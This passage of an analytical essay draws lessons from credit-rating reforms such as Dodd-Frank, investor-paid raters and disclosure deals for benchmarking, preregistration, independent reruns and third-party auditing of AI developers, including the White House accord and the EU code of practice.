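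AI rankings have few such rules to remove, so the equivalent precaution would be for governments and large buyers to avoid writing a particular leaderboard into their contracts.

### Making the agencies liable

Dodd-Frank also increased the penalties for inaccurate ratings and made it easier to sue the rating agencies. Like the Gujarat rules, these changes were meant to alter evaluators' financial incentives, in this case by making inflated ratings more expensive for the agencies.

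*Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found no evidence that they became more accurate. After the Act, rating agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that did not go on to default. Their downgrades also became less informative.

A heavier penalty for generous ratings could lead a rating agency to issue more false warnings. Suppose a generous rating costs the agency $10 million if the company defaults, and a harsh one costs it $500,000 in lost goodwill if the company doesn't. For a company with a 4% chance of default, the generous rating costs the agency $400,000 on average and the harsh one $480,000, so it chooses the generous one. If the law doubles the penalty for generosity, the generous rating costs $800,000 on average, so the agency chooses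 the harsh one, which will be a false warning 96 times in 100.

Dimitrov and colleagues attribute their results to agencies protecting their reputations. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P had more future business to lose. But the new law covered every agency at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Companies also default less in a recovery, so more low ratings turn out to be false warnings even if the agencies don't change how they rate. The researchers adjusted for companies' finances and the state of the economy, but this can't fully make up for the missing comparison group.

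The lower ratings may also have done harm. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies, which had the most to fear from another downgrade, cut their borrowing and investment relative to similar unrated companies.

One part of the liability reform lasted only days. The Act exposed rating agencies to lawsuits under Section 11 if a prospectus quoted their ratings, so they refused to let issuers quote them. Securities rules required prospectuses for many asset-backed bonds to include the ratings, so that market stalled. The SEC told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out, then extended the exemption indefinitely. AI auditors facing heavy liability could likewise refuse to let anyone publish their findings, or they could warn about every model.

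### Changing who chooses and pays the rater

The United States came close to reforming credit ratings along the lines of the Gujarat system. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker under which a board would choose the agency that gave a structured product its first rating. The final Act replaced the amendment with a study, which the SEC published in December 2012, and the SEC never set up the board. Opponents had argued that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might take an assigned rating for a government endorsement. Giving more work to agencies with better records would weaken the first objection, but for long-term debt the board would have to wait years to see which agencies those were.

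The other option is to have investors pay for ratings. In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (2013), Cornaggia and Cornaggia compared Moody's, which issuers pay, with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Moody's was slower to downgrade companies that later defaulted, although its ratings were more stable. Who paid may not explain the whole difference, because Rapid Ratings used a statistical model of company accounts, while Moody's relied on analysts and deliberately avoided frequent changes. Some investors want that stability, since each change may force them to trade.

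An investor-paid rating agency may do more good by competing with issuer-paid agencies than by replacing them. Han Xia found in 2014 that S&P's ratings responded better to a company's actual credit risk after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began covering the same company. Competition from Fitch made S&P's and Moody's ratings less responsive, but issuers could take their business to Fitch and not to Egan-Jones. This suggests that a second evaluator improves the first one's ratings only if the rated party can't reward the more generous of the two.

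### Publishing every attempt

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every version a developer tests, but Arena has not agreed. This remedy would act on the first step of the loop by changing which scores the public sees.

Credit rating agencies accepted a similar rule in 2008. In an agreement with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, the three largest agencies promised to disclose every home-loan security that issuers submitted for a first review, so that investors could see when an issuer had tried one agency and used another. They also agreed to charge for the review even if the issuer chose another agency. The agreement provides little evidence of whether disclosure works, because issuers had almost stopped selling those securities by then.

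Even partial disclosure would help with AI rankings. If a developer had to state how many versions it had tested and their average score, investors could compare companies by that average while customers looked at the released model. Developers might respond by testing versions on their own panels of voters and entering only the winner on Arena. The winner's Arena score would still exclude any luck that helped it win on the panel, because Arena's votes would be new.

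Registration goes further, since the tester has to say what it will measure before it knows the result. The best evidence comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by a US government institute. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but standard care had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

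Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. A 2020 workshop at the NeurIPS conference reviewed plans for experiments before the researchers ran them. AI developers have no comparable public register for the tests in a launch announcement. If one existed, a developer would have to name its benchmarks, settings and rival models in advance, and readers would notice if a line was missing from the results table.

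Registration would be harder to enforce for AI than for drugs. A drug company can't learn the result of a trial without treating patients, but an AI developer can run public benchmarks hundreds of times during training and then register the ones it expects to win. Registration would work better with private tests that an outside evaluator runs once.

### Running the tests again

Independent reruns are the most widely used remedy for AI scores, because they are cheap and usually don't need the developer's permission. A rerun can change the public figure a great deal, as Epoch AI's test of OpenAI's o3 did. It can also confirm the developer's score, as when Artificial Analysis got almost the same Terminal-Bench result for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had reported. A rerun corrects an inflated score before it influences later buyers, but people trading on launch day may already have acted on it.

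Xia's result for Egan-Jones gives some reason to think that regular reruns also make developers more careful, but nobody has measured this for AI. A researcher could check fairly easily by comparing the scores that developers publish at launch with later independent tests that use the same settings, and seeing whether the gap is smaller for benchmarks that outsiders always rerun. This comparison would not detect contamination, even if the gap were zero.

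### Who should pay AI auditors?

AI auditing usually covers a company's safety practices as well as its models, so outside auditors need access that only the developer can give. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as the first evaluator to work inside the company, and said it would pay for the work itself. It added that the money should come from a pool or from government, but that neither source existed yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

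Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. A consultancy that has built its work around Claude might not welcome a finding that Claude is unsafe, even without pressure from Anthropic.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), through the AI Evaluator Forum. The letter asks that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the company they examine, which would seem to rule out Accenture. It also asks for several evaluators at each company, access equal to that of senior staff, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis and Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI signed in a personal capacity. According to the letter, a standard called AEF-1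 covers some of these terms and has early adopters. The letter links to work by METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), signed too. AVERI is a non-profit that develops methods and standards for auditing AI companies. In January 2026 its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest involves limited checks over a fixed period, while an audit at the highest would have to hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. With a scale like this, readers could judge how much an audit could have found, which they can't do if they know only that a company "passed an audit".

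Unlike the Gujarat experiment, neither the letter nor Anthropic's arrangement takes the choice of evaluator away from the company. Pooled funding would remove only part of the pressure if companies could leave the pool. A developer that supplied a sixth of the money could still threaten to withdraw it after a bad report, so the payments would have to be compulsory or committed years ahead.

Philanthropy can also separate an evaluator's income from its findings. METR, which takes no payment from developers for evaluations, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. That is a lot for a non-profit, but Anthropic expects to put at least $200 million a year into its work with Accenture.

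Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and talking to Hugging Face, so readers may eventually be able to compare several evaluators' findings.

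Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment somewhat support that doubt. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions allow redactions that protect important intellectual property, so they might not have prevented Anthropic's.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord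 is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold the board committee's first review by the same day.

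Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to agree on a fee and scope before knowing which standards to apply.

The companies will choose their own auditors and presumably pay them. The published terms include no pool, no random assignment and no repeat checks. The auditors report to the board committee, and the terms don't mention publication, so each company can apparently decide what the public sees. This arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old rules than to its new ones, though even under the old rules auditors' reports went to a regulator.

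The head of the assessment firm Schellman calls the lack of rules for auditors a "giant loophole" (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*), and her firm sells accredited AI assessments that such rules would favour. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals that skip the work. Both auditors stand to benefit, but the argument is sound because a company that wants only a certificate has no reason to pay for a thorough examination.

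Financial auditing provides some evidence on whether inspecting auditors works. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a board to inspect audit firms, funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers. Some countries refused to let its inspectors in, so researchers could compare auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls. The two groups worked in different countries, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it agrees with the Gujarat result.

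Earlier promises to the White House had a mixed record. In 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden, some of which called for outside oversight. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. More companies joined later, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) scored 16 of them on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. A company may have done more than it disclosed, so a low score doesn't prove that it broke a promise.

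### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which could pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

| | White House accord | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
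| What outsiders assess | Whether the company's controls work | The model's systemic risks |
| Who chooses them | The company | The company |
| Who receives the results | A committee of the company's board | The EU's AI Office |
| Publication | Not mentioned | A summary, where needed to reduce systemic risk |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

The code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help create more.

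After release, the developer must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable versions. It must not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find, and it must not train on their questions or the model's answers without permission. The training ban addresses one way private test questions could leak, though an evaluator would struggle to prove a developer had broken it.

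In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required annual outside audits of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it. A law the state adopted in 2025 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of state, federal and industry proposals, and cautions that it is still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. In a companion article, the center warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public, for example by neglecting the harms that affect people most.

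Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed both the accord and the European code. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the code's safety chapter. Meta refused to sign the code. It must still comply with the AI Act, but it has to show the AI Office in some other way that it has assessed its models' risks.
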